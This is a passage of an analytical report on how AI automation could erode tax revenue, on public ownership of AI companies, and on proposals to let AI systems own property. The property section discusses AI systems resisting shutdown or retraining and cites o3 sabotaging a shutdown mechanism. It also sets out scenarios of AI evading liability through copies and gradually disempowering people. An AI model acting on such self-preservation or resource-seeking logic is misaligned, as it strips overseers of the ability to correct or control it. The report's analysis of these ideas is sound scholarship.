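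Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR, 2026) works through a similar case in which wages fall from 40% of output to 20% by 2075. Taxes take 46% of wages and 27% of profits, so the government loses wage taxes worth 9.2% of output and gains profit taxes worth 5.4%. Total tax falls from about 38% of output to under 35%. The OBR puts this case at the upper end of what economists have considered, and its main projection keeps the wage share unchanged. Even without any automation shock, it expects government spending to rise from 40% of output in 2030 to 49% in 2075.

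Both calculations hold output fixed. If automation doubled output while halving labour's share, total pay would stay the same, and so would the tax on it. But that tax would cover a smaller share of government spending if pensions and other costs grew with the economy.

Raising the tax rate on wages would help only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is

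s/(1 + ηs),

where s is labour's share of output and η measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. The next table sets η at 0.5.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that wage taxes can raise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% of output |
| 30% | 87% | 26% of output |
| 10% | 95% | 10% of output |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% of output |

Federal, state and local taxes in the United States together come to about 25% of output. If labour's share of output were 30%, a tax of 87% on all wages would barely raise that much.

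### What governments could tax instead

The table sets out the main alternatives, including a tax on tokens, the units by which AI companies already charge.

| Claim | What the government takes | How people could avoid it | Korinek and Lockwood's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Part of what households spend | Undeclared sales, home production | The main source of revenue once wages shrink |
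| Profit tax | Part of what companies earn | Moving profits to low-tax countries | Tax rents heavily, and normal returns only as a fallback |
| Compute tax | A charge on chips or data centres | Building them abroad | Mainly for a later stage, because it discourages investment |
| Token tax | A surcharge on AI output | Running a downloaded model privately | Suitable if only final consumers pay it |
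| Land tax | Part of the rent of unimproved land | Disputing the valuation, since land cannot move | More useful as capital's share grows |
| Wealth tax | Part of what people own | Hiding assets or moving them abroad | A single surprise levy is efficient in theory but resembles expropriation |
| Public shareholding | Part of companies' dividends and growth | Paying out little, or issuing shares without votes | Can share the gains without discouraging investment |

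Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes because they fall on existing wealth as well as wages. A permanent 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Someone with $1 million can then buy goods worth $800,000 before tax, whether the money came from work or an inheritance. The rate is the same whenever people spend, so the tax does not discourage saving. Replacing all American taxes this way would require a rate of about 37.5%. Although the rate is flat, the system still favours poorer people if the government returns some of the money in equal payments.

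High rates would encourage people to cheat or to make things at home. The revenue could also arrive very late. The thrifty family in the earlier wealth example earned $100,000, a 10% return on $1 million, and spent only a fifth of it. That family would pay about $5,500, while a family that spent all of the same income would pay about $27,000.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments tax capital itself if nearly all of it belongs to AI systems or to owners who consume almost nothing. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever the government takes now can no longer grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of all capital. Suppose capital grows by 20% a year before tax. A 10% tax would at first raise two and a half times as much as a 4% tax, but after about 14 years the 4% tax would raise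 more. The 4% figure is only an illustration, since a different assumption about how willing people are to wait gives a best rate of 11%.

While people still do most of the consuming, the case for taxing profits depends on where the profits come from. In the earlier example, a shortage let the owner of a $1,000 machine charge $150 a year more than was needed to make it worth buying. The government can take most of that $150 and the owner will still buy the machine. If there is no shortage, a 20% tax on the normal $50 return leaves the owner with 4%, so they will invest in something that pays 5% instead. Governments cannot easily tell the two situations apart. An AI developer's huge profit might come from a lack of competition, or it might be the reward for a risky investment.

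Multinational companies can also move profits by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and recording the profits there, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*. They propose a token tax, which governments would collect where people use the AI. At a 10% rate, a company would owe ten cents for every $1 it charged for tokens. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check the token counts. The tax would be harder to collect from people who run models on their own computers.

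Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers from a token tax, as Korinek and Lockwood also recommend, so that it does not discourage firms from using AI in production. But in an automated economy, this exemption would leave much of AI's work outside the tax. A phone factory run by AI would pay no token tax, and the government would instead raise revenue through an ordinary sales tax on the phones. A token tax could therefore supplement a general consumption tax but not replace it.

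A land tax does not discourage production, because nobody makes land. Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to radio frequencies, satellite orbits and perhaps unique collections of data. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so even a tax that took all of that 5% would not replace taxes on wages unless land became much scarcer.

It is hard to convince owners that a one-time levy on wealth will not be repeated. If they expect another, they will save less or move their assets. A regular wealth tax has much the same effect as a tax on returns. For example, a yearly tax of 1% on an asset that earns 5% takes a fifth of the return.

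Governments have made changes on this scale before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points to modern income taxes in the early 20th century and the spread of value-added taxes in the second half of the century. He adds that such responses to economic change sometimes came late.

### Public ownership of AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed moving taxes from labour to capital (Angelo, 2026). OpenAI also proposed a national wealth fund, with AI companies providing some of the initial money (Fortune, 2026). Under a plan from its chief executive, Sam Altman, six large companies would each give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these shares at about $800 billion.

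A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a fund that pays dividends to the public and supports housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The AI companies it covers would have to hand over half their equity once, and the government would receive votes and seats on their boards, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The report warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

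The next table assumes a fund pays out 4% of its value each year. The second row uses a 50% stake in the six companies in Altman's plan, although Sanders's bill might cover different companies.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Payout per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $32 billion | $95 |
| 50% of the same companies | $8 trillion | $320 billion | $940 |
| As much per person as Norway's fund | $130 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $15,700 |

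At today's share prices, a half stake in the six companies would replace only a sixth of the revenue that the US would lose if the labour share halved. But AI that could take over so much work would probably make at least some of these companies far more valuable. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see public shareholding as insurance. The fund would grow if AI replaced workers and wage tax revenue shrank, and the government would still collect wage taxes if AI disappointed and the fund earned little.

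The insurance works best if governments acquire the shares early. A fund that buys at market prices makes an unusually large profit only if companies do better than investors already expect. The fund also has to keep its capital. Hill and Menke criticise Altman's plan because the government would gradually spend the fund. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if share prices rose by 10% a year. Norway keeps its capital invested, and its fund now contributes more to the national budget than oil does.

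Ownership also creates conflicts of interest. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the US government has acquired or announced a stake. It cites the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who asks which supplier would win a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one and the other offered a better price. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it restricted the company's products. Non-voting shares might reduce the temptation to interfere, but the government would still profit from regulating the company lightly.

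### The intelligence curse

These proposals would give governments the means to support people who do not work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that governments would want to. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, so companies will stop employing them.
2. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten leaders' power, by voting or revolting.
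3. Once the money comes from AI, spending on schools, health and fair courts no longer pays for itself.
4. In the long run, institutions follow such incentives, partly because those that resist fall behind their rivals.

They conclude that most people could become poor and powerless in a very rich economy. Parents might still want human teachers, but by default nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

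The first premise requires more than machines that can do every task, because people might still be cheaper for some of them. The third premise is convincing for education that prepares people for jobs, but weaker for spending that never paid for itself, such as care for people with severe dementia. Governments already provide such care, so they must have other reasons to spend money on people.

Drago and Laine support the fourth premise by citing the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming favoured rigid hierarchies while industry rewarded states with educated workers and free scientists. Competition between states strengthens the premise. In the tree example, if a state took 4% of its capital each year for its citizens, after 20 years it would have less than half the capital of a rival that took nothing. But a lead in capital matters to a state's survival only if it brings military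 or political power, and the rival's citizens would have to put up with receiving nothing for 20 years.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the United States, the figure for corporate income taxes is 7%, so there is no sign yet of a shift toward relying on companies for revenue.

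### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil or minerals, are the closest existing case of governments that do not depend on their people's work. Many have governed badly, and economists speak of a "resource curse". The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Its long history of war makes it hard to tell how much of this poverty the minerals caused.

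Drago and Laine take a more informative comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each country from then on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Irwin and colleagues include Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

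Two governments with the same income from resources treated their people very differently. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and use armed drones instead of soldiers.

Norway was already a stable democracy with capable, honest officials when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for democracies that build their institutions before the money arrives, but much less so for people who live under autocrats.

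AI income also differs from oil income in ways that could make the resource curse stronger. Oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and engineers, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could replace all of those people, and it would not run out. But AI companies, unlike oilfields, may be able to move abroad, so a government that depended on them might have less power over them than an oil state has over its wells.

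### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from government budgets to the whole of society. They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state both through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to function. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats needed educated workers, and investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

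A state needs people to do its work as well as to pay taxes. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Officials and judges have discretion in how they apply the law. If AI did these jobs, a leader could have a cruel order carried out without the cooperation of thousands of people.

People could lose their influence over governments without any AI system seizing power. Each ministry might automate because AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, and each country might automate its army because its rivals do. Crime might fall and services might improve. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. Companies that gained from automation could use their profits to influence politics, and the resulting policies could increase those profits.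 Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose the ability to meet even their basic needs, and say that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing this.

The argument is hard to test. Every society so far has depended on human work, so we can't measure how much of people's influence comes from being needed and how much from voting, law and shared values. Oil states depend less on human work but still need it, and they have turned out very differently from one another.

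### Votes, law, habit and pensions

Elections give governments a reason to look after people who pay no tax. A politician who cut payments to most of the population would expect to lose, wherever the money came from. Drago and Laine's second premise includes votes, so their conclusion holds in a democracy only if votes lose their effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this could happen through automated security forces and decisions too complex for voters to follow. The dispute is therefore about whether elected governments can keep control of the AI systems that carry out their orders.

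Laws and habits could also protect people for a long time. Constitutions are hard to change, and citizens who are used to free schools expect to keep them. Drago and Laine agree that institutions have great inertia, but they expect incentives to outweigh it eventually. Law also protects owners, and the constitutional doubts about Sanders's bill show how existing rights could prevent the public from getting a larger share.

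Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power without working. Britain raises its state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects spending on it to rise from 5% to 9% of output over 50 years, partly because of this rule. David Miles of the OBR told a UK Parliament committee that health care and support for the elderly account for almost all the projected growth in government spending. If automation held wages down, pensions would still rise by at least 2.5% a year, while the wage taxes that help pay for them shrank.

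Unemployed people have done less well than pensioners. British unemployment benefits fell relative to average earnings until the early 2000s, and by default the law raises most working-age benefits only with inflation. On the OBR's assumptions, that rule would more than halve their value relative to earnings over 50 years. Pensioners may do better because many voters feel they earned their pensions, have parents who receive one, or expect to receive one themselves. A majority without jobs would also have many votes and a common interest. But today's pensioners live in a state that still needs the workers who support them, so their success does not show what would happen if the state needed nobody's work.

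### Countries with little AI to tax

For many governments, the income from AI would be earned in another country. Irwin and colleagues call the few countries with most of the advanced chips the "Compute North" and those that have to rent them the "Compute South". The leading AI companies are also concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China.

Suppose a household in a country without an AI industry pays a local accountant $100. The government collects $30 in income tax and $20 in sales tax. If the household buys the same service from a foreign AI company for $100, the government still gets the $20 but loses the $30. A tax on profits would not help if the company recorded its profits in another country. The government would have to raise the sales tax from 20% to 50% to make up the loss on this purchase.

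The accountant has also lost the income that paid for their purchases. A country has to pay for imported AI with exports or with income from assets abroad. If AI makes its workers' exports worth less, its people will have less to spend, and a consumption tax will raise less. Richer countries are exposed too, and the OBR lists gains that go offshore among the risks to Britain's public finances.

Governments in this position have several options, each with limits.

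- They could tax AI services where people use them, as Irwin and colleagues propose. Those researchers also discuss the danger that AI superpowers could block such taxes.
- They could buy shares in foreign AI companies before wages fall, much as Norway invests its oil money abroad. At the prices in Altman's plan, even 0.1% of the six companies would cost $16 billion, which many poor countries could not afford.
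- They could tax minerals or land that AI companies need. This would work best where the companies had few other suppliers, and it would carry the same political dangers as oil.
- They could use open models and avoid paying a foreign developer's profit margin. They would still need chips and electricity, and would often have to rent the chips from abroad.
- They could attract data centres and tax them. Countries that compete for the same data centres may have to offer low taxes, and the profits from the chips and models would still mostly go elsewhere.

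Poor countries could depend on transfers from rich ones, but Drago and Laine doubt that governments would extend a basic income to noncitizens. They also expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once they no longer need workers. Voting offers little protection, because people in the Congo cannot vote out an American or Chinese government that keeps the income from AI at home.

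## Whether AI systems could own, earn and buy

The income from automated production could also stay with the AI systems that earn it. Three arrangements can look like this from outside, but an AI owns something in only one of them.

| Arrangement | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI handles money for an owner | An agent in the Andon Labs trial buys advertising with a debit card. | The owner can cancel the card and take back the money. |
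| An AI controls a company that people own on paper | Shareholders approve whatever a phone company's AI chief executive proposes. | They can vote to replace the AI, if they know enough to want to. |
| An AI owns property in its own right | An AI sells its services, keeps the fee and can sue anyone who takes it. | They can trade with the AI or tax it, but the money is not theirs. |

The second arrangement could arise without anyone choosing it. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warns that AI systems could be so useful that managers become complacent and leave them in charge.

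Digital money makes the third arrangement harder to recognise. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI agents hold their own cryptographic wallets, independent of any human operator. If only the AI has the key to a wallet, nobody else can easily spend what is in it. This gives the AI practical control of the money, which is different from legal ownership. If someone stole the key, the AI could not sue, though the person or company that owned the AI might.

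### What the law allows now

AI systems are currently property. They cannot make enforceable contracts, and their owners can take whatever the systems earn, forbid them to work for anyone else or delete them, as Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026).

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows something close to AI ownership through the limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC are called its members, and a private contract called an operating agreement sets its rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

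1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the AI's hardware and software to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company can still own a house, sign contracts and go to court, and it now owns the AI that runs it. In more than twenty states, an LLC dissolves by default after 90 days without members, but the operating agreement can change this rule, as Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). Other states would normally recognise a company that one state allows.

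The lawyer Matt Scherer replies that courts would not tolerate such a company, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that the same statute lets an LLC exist for a time without members (its owners), so the definition cannot be a strict requirement. That provision shows that an LLC can survive a temporary lack of members, but it is weaker evidence that a court would accept a permanent lack. Bayern's fallback is two LLCs that are each other's only member.

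Several US states have moved to deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets companies own property and sue. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, published by AI Frontiers, also lists North Dakota and Tennessee. Liebman disagrees about North Dakota, because legislators removed the ban from the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's bill passed in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March by 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

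Cody Maynard, the sponsor of the Oklahoma bill, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). But bans on AI personhood may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal owner would be a company, and the bans leave companies' personhood intact. A Missouri bill would also bar AI from managing or directing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

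### The case for AI property

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to move in the opposite direction. They argue that letting AI systems own property would make people safer, whether or not the systems can feel anything. Their argument has seven premises:

1. AI systems that can pursue large goals will probably have some goals that people do not share, because nobody knows how to prevent this.
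2. Under present law, the owner of such a system will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will have reason to resist. Each side does better by attacking first.
3. A promise to treat AI systems well would not end this conflict. Anything it gave them would cost people something, so the systems would expect people to break it.
4. Trade benefits both sides, and courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a vaccine design. They could not enforce an agreement not to destroy each other, since the courts might not survive a breach.
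5. After enough deals, both sides gain more from trading than they could from winning a fight.
6. A contract is worth little to an AI that cannot keep its earnings or sue people who harm it, so AI systems also need rights to property and compensation.
7. People will continue to have something that AI systems want.

Some evidence supports the second premise. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the conflict with invented payoffs.

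| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Now suppose they can also trade, and each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

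Salib and Goldstein write that if the two sides valued later gains less than immediate ones, they would generally need more deals. That is true only if both are patient enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3,000. To reach 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% per deal. This is easy enough to meet with one deal a day, since it allows a discount of about 20% a year, but with one deal a year it requires almost perfect patience.

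Trade also does not guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a side expecting an attack still does better to attack first. They think legal rights would help by showing each side that the other intends to trade.

The seventh premise relies on comparative advantage. Like Smith's argument about wages, it fails if AI systems run short of energy, which people also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that the premise fails in this case.

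A companion essay, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, adds that AI systems will work harder, invent more and choose more valuable work if they can keep what they earn. It cites an estimate that ending serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86%. But serfs needed a reason to work hard because they were people with lives of their own. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers could, at least in principle, design AI agents that have no wish to shirk. The comparison holds only if developers fail to do this, so the argument still depends on its first premise.

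### Power, copies and unpaid damages

An AI that can own property might use its wealth to buy weapons, political influence or the means to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein answer that property would also give it something to lose. A fine cannot deter a system that owns nothing and expects its owner to delete it. They would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and would require them to report how they use computing power. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. These rules depend on people being able to see what the systems are doing, and the most capable models are already becoming harder to oversee.

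Copying an AI makes it unclear who owns what. Suppose a bookkeeping AI earns $1 million and somebody starts 999 copies, each with a memory of earning the money. The law could give everything to the original or $1,000 to each of the 1,000 systems. If the AI instead owed $1 million, it could start a copy with no debts and switch itself off. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the swarm-like nature of today's leading AI systems makes them a poor fit for personhood. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for a register that would give each agent a unique identifier. The register would settle which account a payment belongs to, but legislators would still have to decide whether a copy inherits the original's money and debts.

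People could also use AI-owned companies to avoid paying for damage. Suppose a firm with $10 million runs 100 delivery robots, and a serious accident costs $1 million. The firm can pay for ten accidents. If it splits into 100 companies with one robot and $100,000 each, every victim can recover only a tenth of their loss. If the robots share a faulty AI model and all crash on the same day, the damage is $100 million. Claudio Zucca makes both points in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), and concludes that the most important factor is the incentive for the model's developer, who now bears only a small part of such losses.

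Hoel and Aguirre's more basic objection is that human-like rights require consciousness, which they think current AI systems are unlikely to have. Salib and Goldstein reply that companies own property without feeling anything, and that rights can prevent conflict as long as AI systems respond to incentives. This is a good argument that the rights would work, but the law lets companies own property because people ultimately benefit. If an AI has no interests and no person has a claim on its wealth, that wealth may benefit nobody.

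### Institutions for a market of agents

Markets have long needed ways to identify people. Hadfield and Koh note that the state of Qin in ancient China imposed surnames so it could tax people, and that Athenians had to be registered citizens to own land or enforce contracts in court. They suggest that AI agents will need similar institutions, each of which raises a problem.

| Institution | What it would do | Problem |
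|---|---|---|
| Register of agents, with an accountable person for each | Tell a customer whom to sue | Courts rarely hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. |
| Legal personhood, with assets in the agent's name | Let a court seize the agent's money | Agents would need enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. |
| Records of past conduct | Warn others about agents that break contracts | A permanent record could punish one accident for ever, and agents might falsify records. |
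| Licences for work such as law or finance | Keep untested agents out of risky markets | Agents' behaviour is hard to predict, especially when many interact. |
| Approved trading platforms | Let regulators watch transactions | Regulators may not be able to keep up. |

Most of these institutions would be useful even if AI systems never owned anything. For example, a human-owned company could register its AI agents and leave a deposit with a court to pay for any damage they cause. The case for AI ownership therefore depends mainly on the claim that AI systems will have goals of their own.

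### Whether production needs human customers

A fully automated economy would not necessarily need human customers, because machines and their owners can buy things too. People often object that full automation would defeat itself, since workers without wages could not buy what the machines made. This is a real problem for a company that sells phones to workers, but not necessarily for the whole economy.

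In the following invented economy, AI systems own and run every firm. The firms sell only energy, chips and repairs, all at the same price per unit. The table shows one year's sales.

| Product | Sold to energy firms | Sold to chip firms | Sold to repair firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Chips | 35 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| Repairs | 25 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Total bought | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |

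Each group of firms spends exactly what it earns. Suppose each group can turn its purchases into 20% more units of its own product by the next year, so that the energy firms turn 100 units of purchases into 120 units of energy. Every number in the table then grows by 20% a year, and after ten years output is about six times as large, even though no person has bought anything.

If people took a tenth of each year's output, growth would fall to 8%, and if they took a sixth, it would stop. Human consumption in this economy uses up things that firms could have used to expand. Growth would also eventually stop if firms ran out of land, minerals or places to release heat. It would stop too if firms held on to their money instead of spending it, because some products would go unsold, but people's absence would not be the cause.

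An economy in which AI makes only more AI could develop even if nobody wanted it. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or more AI. Some machines are "mutants" that tend to copy themselves faster than normal machines do. Buyers cannot reliably tell the two apart, so the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI making AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Better inspection might prevent this by helping buyers identify the mutants.

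Everything in the circular economy has a price, because some firm will give up something else to get it. But each product is useful only for making more energy, chips and repairs. If people plan to use the output one day, the firms are saving on their behalf, and the growth has value as a pension fund does. If people never receive any of it, it has value only if the AI systems themselves can benefit. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. More chips would help it do so, but they would be good for the AI only if it has interests, rather than merely acting as if it did. If it has none, the economy could grow for ever without benefiting anyone. Output and growth therefore don't require human customers, but the output is worth producing only if somebody benefits from it.

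### If AI systems saved most of their earnings

Giving AI systems property would first reduce their owners' income. Suppose that, of every $100 of output, AI work earns $60, other capital earns $30 and human work earns $10. People receive the full $100 if they own everything, but only $40 if AI systems keep their earnings. The Windfall Trust essay suggests that developers might still get a share of what their AI systems earn, to give them a reason to build the systems.

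Later incomes would depend on saving. The next table leaves out earnings from work and assumes that all capital earns 10% a year. AI systems start with 1% of the capital and save 90% of their income, while people save 30% of theirs.

| Year | People's income | AI systems' income | AI systems' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 80 | 1,050 | 990 | 48% |
| 160 | 11,200 | 973,000 | 99% |

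People's income grows by 3% a year throughout, so the AI systems' saving does not in itself make people poorer. But total income growth rises from about 3% to almost 9% a year, and people get none of the extra growth.

This weakens the essay's main reply to worries about inequality. The reply is that even if AI systems consumed half of all resources, people would be better off once faster growth had made output more than double what it would otherwise have been. If AI rights raised growth from 3% to 4% a year, people would break even after about 72 years. But this holds only if the AI systems' share stays at half. If they save more than people do, their share keeps rising.

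People could even become poorer in absolute terms where they compete with AI systems for something scarce, such as land. If both spent the same fraction of their income on land, people would occupy 99% of it at the start and about 1% after 160 years. By then they would have over a hundred times as much income to spend on machine-made goods, but they might not be able to afford anywhere to live. People who owned land would do much better because the AI systems would have to pay them rent, but they would lose this protection if they sold it.

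The AI systems' savings would also do little to raise wages, because in Restrepo's model extra compute no longer increases wages once machines can do every task.

The essay proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems own them. The revenue would depend heavily on the type of tax. In year 80, AI systems spend only about 99 of their income of 990, so a 25% tax on what they buy would raise about 20. A yearly tax of 6.7% on their capital would raise about 660, more than half as much as people's own income, and would slow the growth of AI wealth to about 3%. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing capital directly in this case.

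Salib and Goldstein warn that very heavy taxes on AI systems would make their property rights meaningless and remove their reason to cooperate, even though AI systems without votes might seem easy to tax. They note that governments rarely tax foreign companies that heavily, because doing so would destroy the gains from trade. A tax on AI wealth would therefore have to be high enough to stop the AI systems' share from growing, but low enough that they would rather pay it than fight it.
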